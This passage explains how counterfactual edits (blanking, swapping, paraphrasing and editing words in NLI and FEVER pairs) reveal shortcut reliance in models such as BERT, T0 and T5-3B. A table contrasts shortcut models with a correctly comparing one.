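Changing the texts and checking the model's predictions is a more direct test that doesn't depend on an explanation method. The table shows several such changes to the running pair. The "telltale word" model predicts "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "walking" and "entailment" otherwise. The "overlap" model predicts "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise and "contradiction" otherwise. The last column describes a model that compares the two texts correctly.

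| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Telltale word | Overlap | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two women are running | Two men are walking | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Blank the premise | (empty) | Two men are walking | contradiction | contradiction | no basis for an answer |
| Swap the premise | Two men are walking slowly | Two men are walking | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
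| Swap it for a paraphrase | Two men are strolling | Two men are walking | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| Edit the decisive word | Two women are running | Two men are standing | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| Make the overlap misleading | Two women near two men are walking | Two men are walking | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

All three models give the same label to the original pair, and only the last change separates them all. Blanking the premise doesn't distinguish the two shortcuts. It may not even reveal them, because a model that compares the texts must still label a pair with an empty premise, and that label may happen to be "contradiction". One unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, so researchers need to measure accuracy over many pairs.

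Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, tested T0, a text-generating model with 11 billion parameters, with and without the premise. When they fine-tuned it to give only a label, it labeled 87.2% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, and 63.7% when it saw only the hypothesis. When they trained it to write an explanation after the label, the figures were 90.9% and 33.1%. They conclude that the explanations stopped the model from exploiting clues in the hypothesis. That's plausible, but a model that gives every hypothesis the same label when the premise is missing could also score 33.1%.

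Swapping the evidence avoids this problem because both versions have a correct answer. For each of 239 FEVER claim-evidence pairs, Schuster and colleagues wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence, then matched both claims with both pieces of evidence to make four pairs. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that reads only the claim can't beat chance on the whole set. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar fall, from 85.6% to 55.1%, and special training raised the lower figure only to 60.0%. VitaminC, a later dataset described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), also pairs a claim with two very similar pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that contradicts it.

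A model that fails this test could be relying on either wording or memory. For the Halep claim, both would lead to "refutes" even given evidence that she has never won. Replacing her name with an invented one would help separate the two, because the words "failed to" would still point to "refutes" but the model would have no memory of the player to rely on.

Editing a decisive word can also reveal a shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a BERT model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. They changed questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% changed. An attribution method might well have given "same" a high score in the original questions, even though the model wasn't using the word's meaning properly.

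Kavumba and colleagues also used SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the correct label. T5-3B, another text-generating model, labeled 88.9% correctly when the hypothesis was edited but only 69.6% when the premise was edited. A model that relied on the hypothesis would show this gap, because an unchanged hypothesis would still lead it to the old label. Training with explanations raised the two scores to 93.5% and 83.0%. On HANS, however, the same training lowered T5-3B's score from 46.3% to 30.3% on the examples about runs of words, and from 38.6% to 17.1% on those about phrases and clauses. T0's scores on those examples rose. Training with explanations can therefore make a model less dependent on the hypothesis but more easily misled by overlap.
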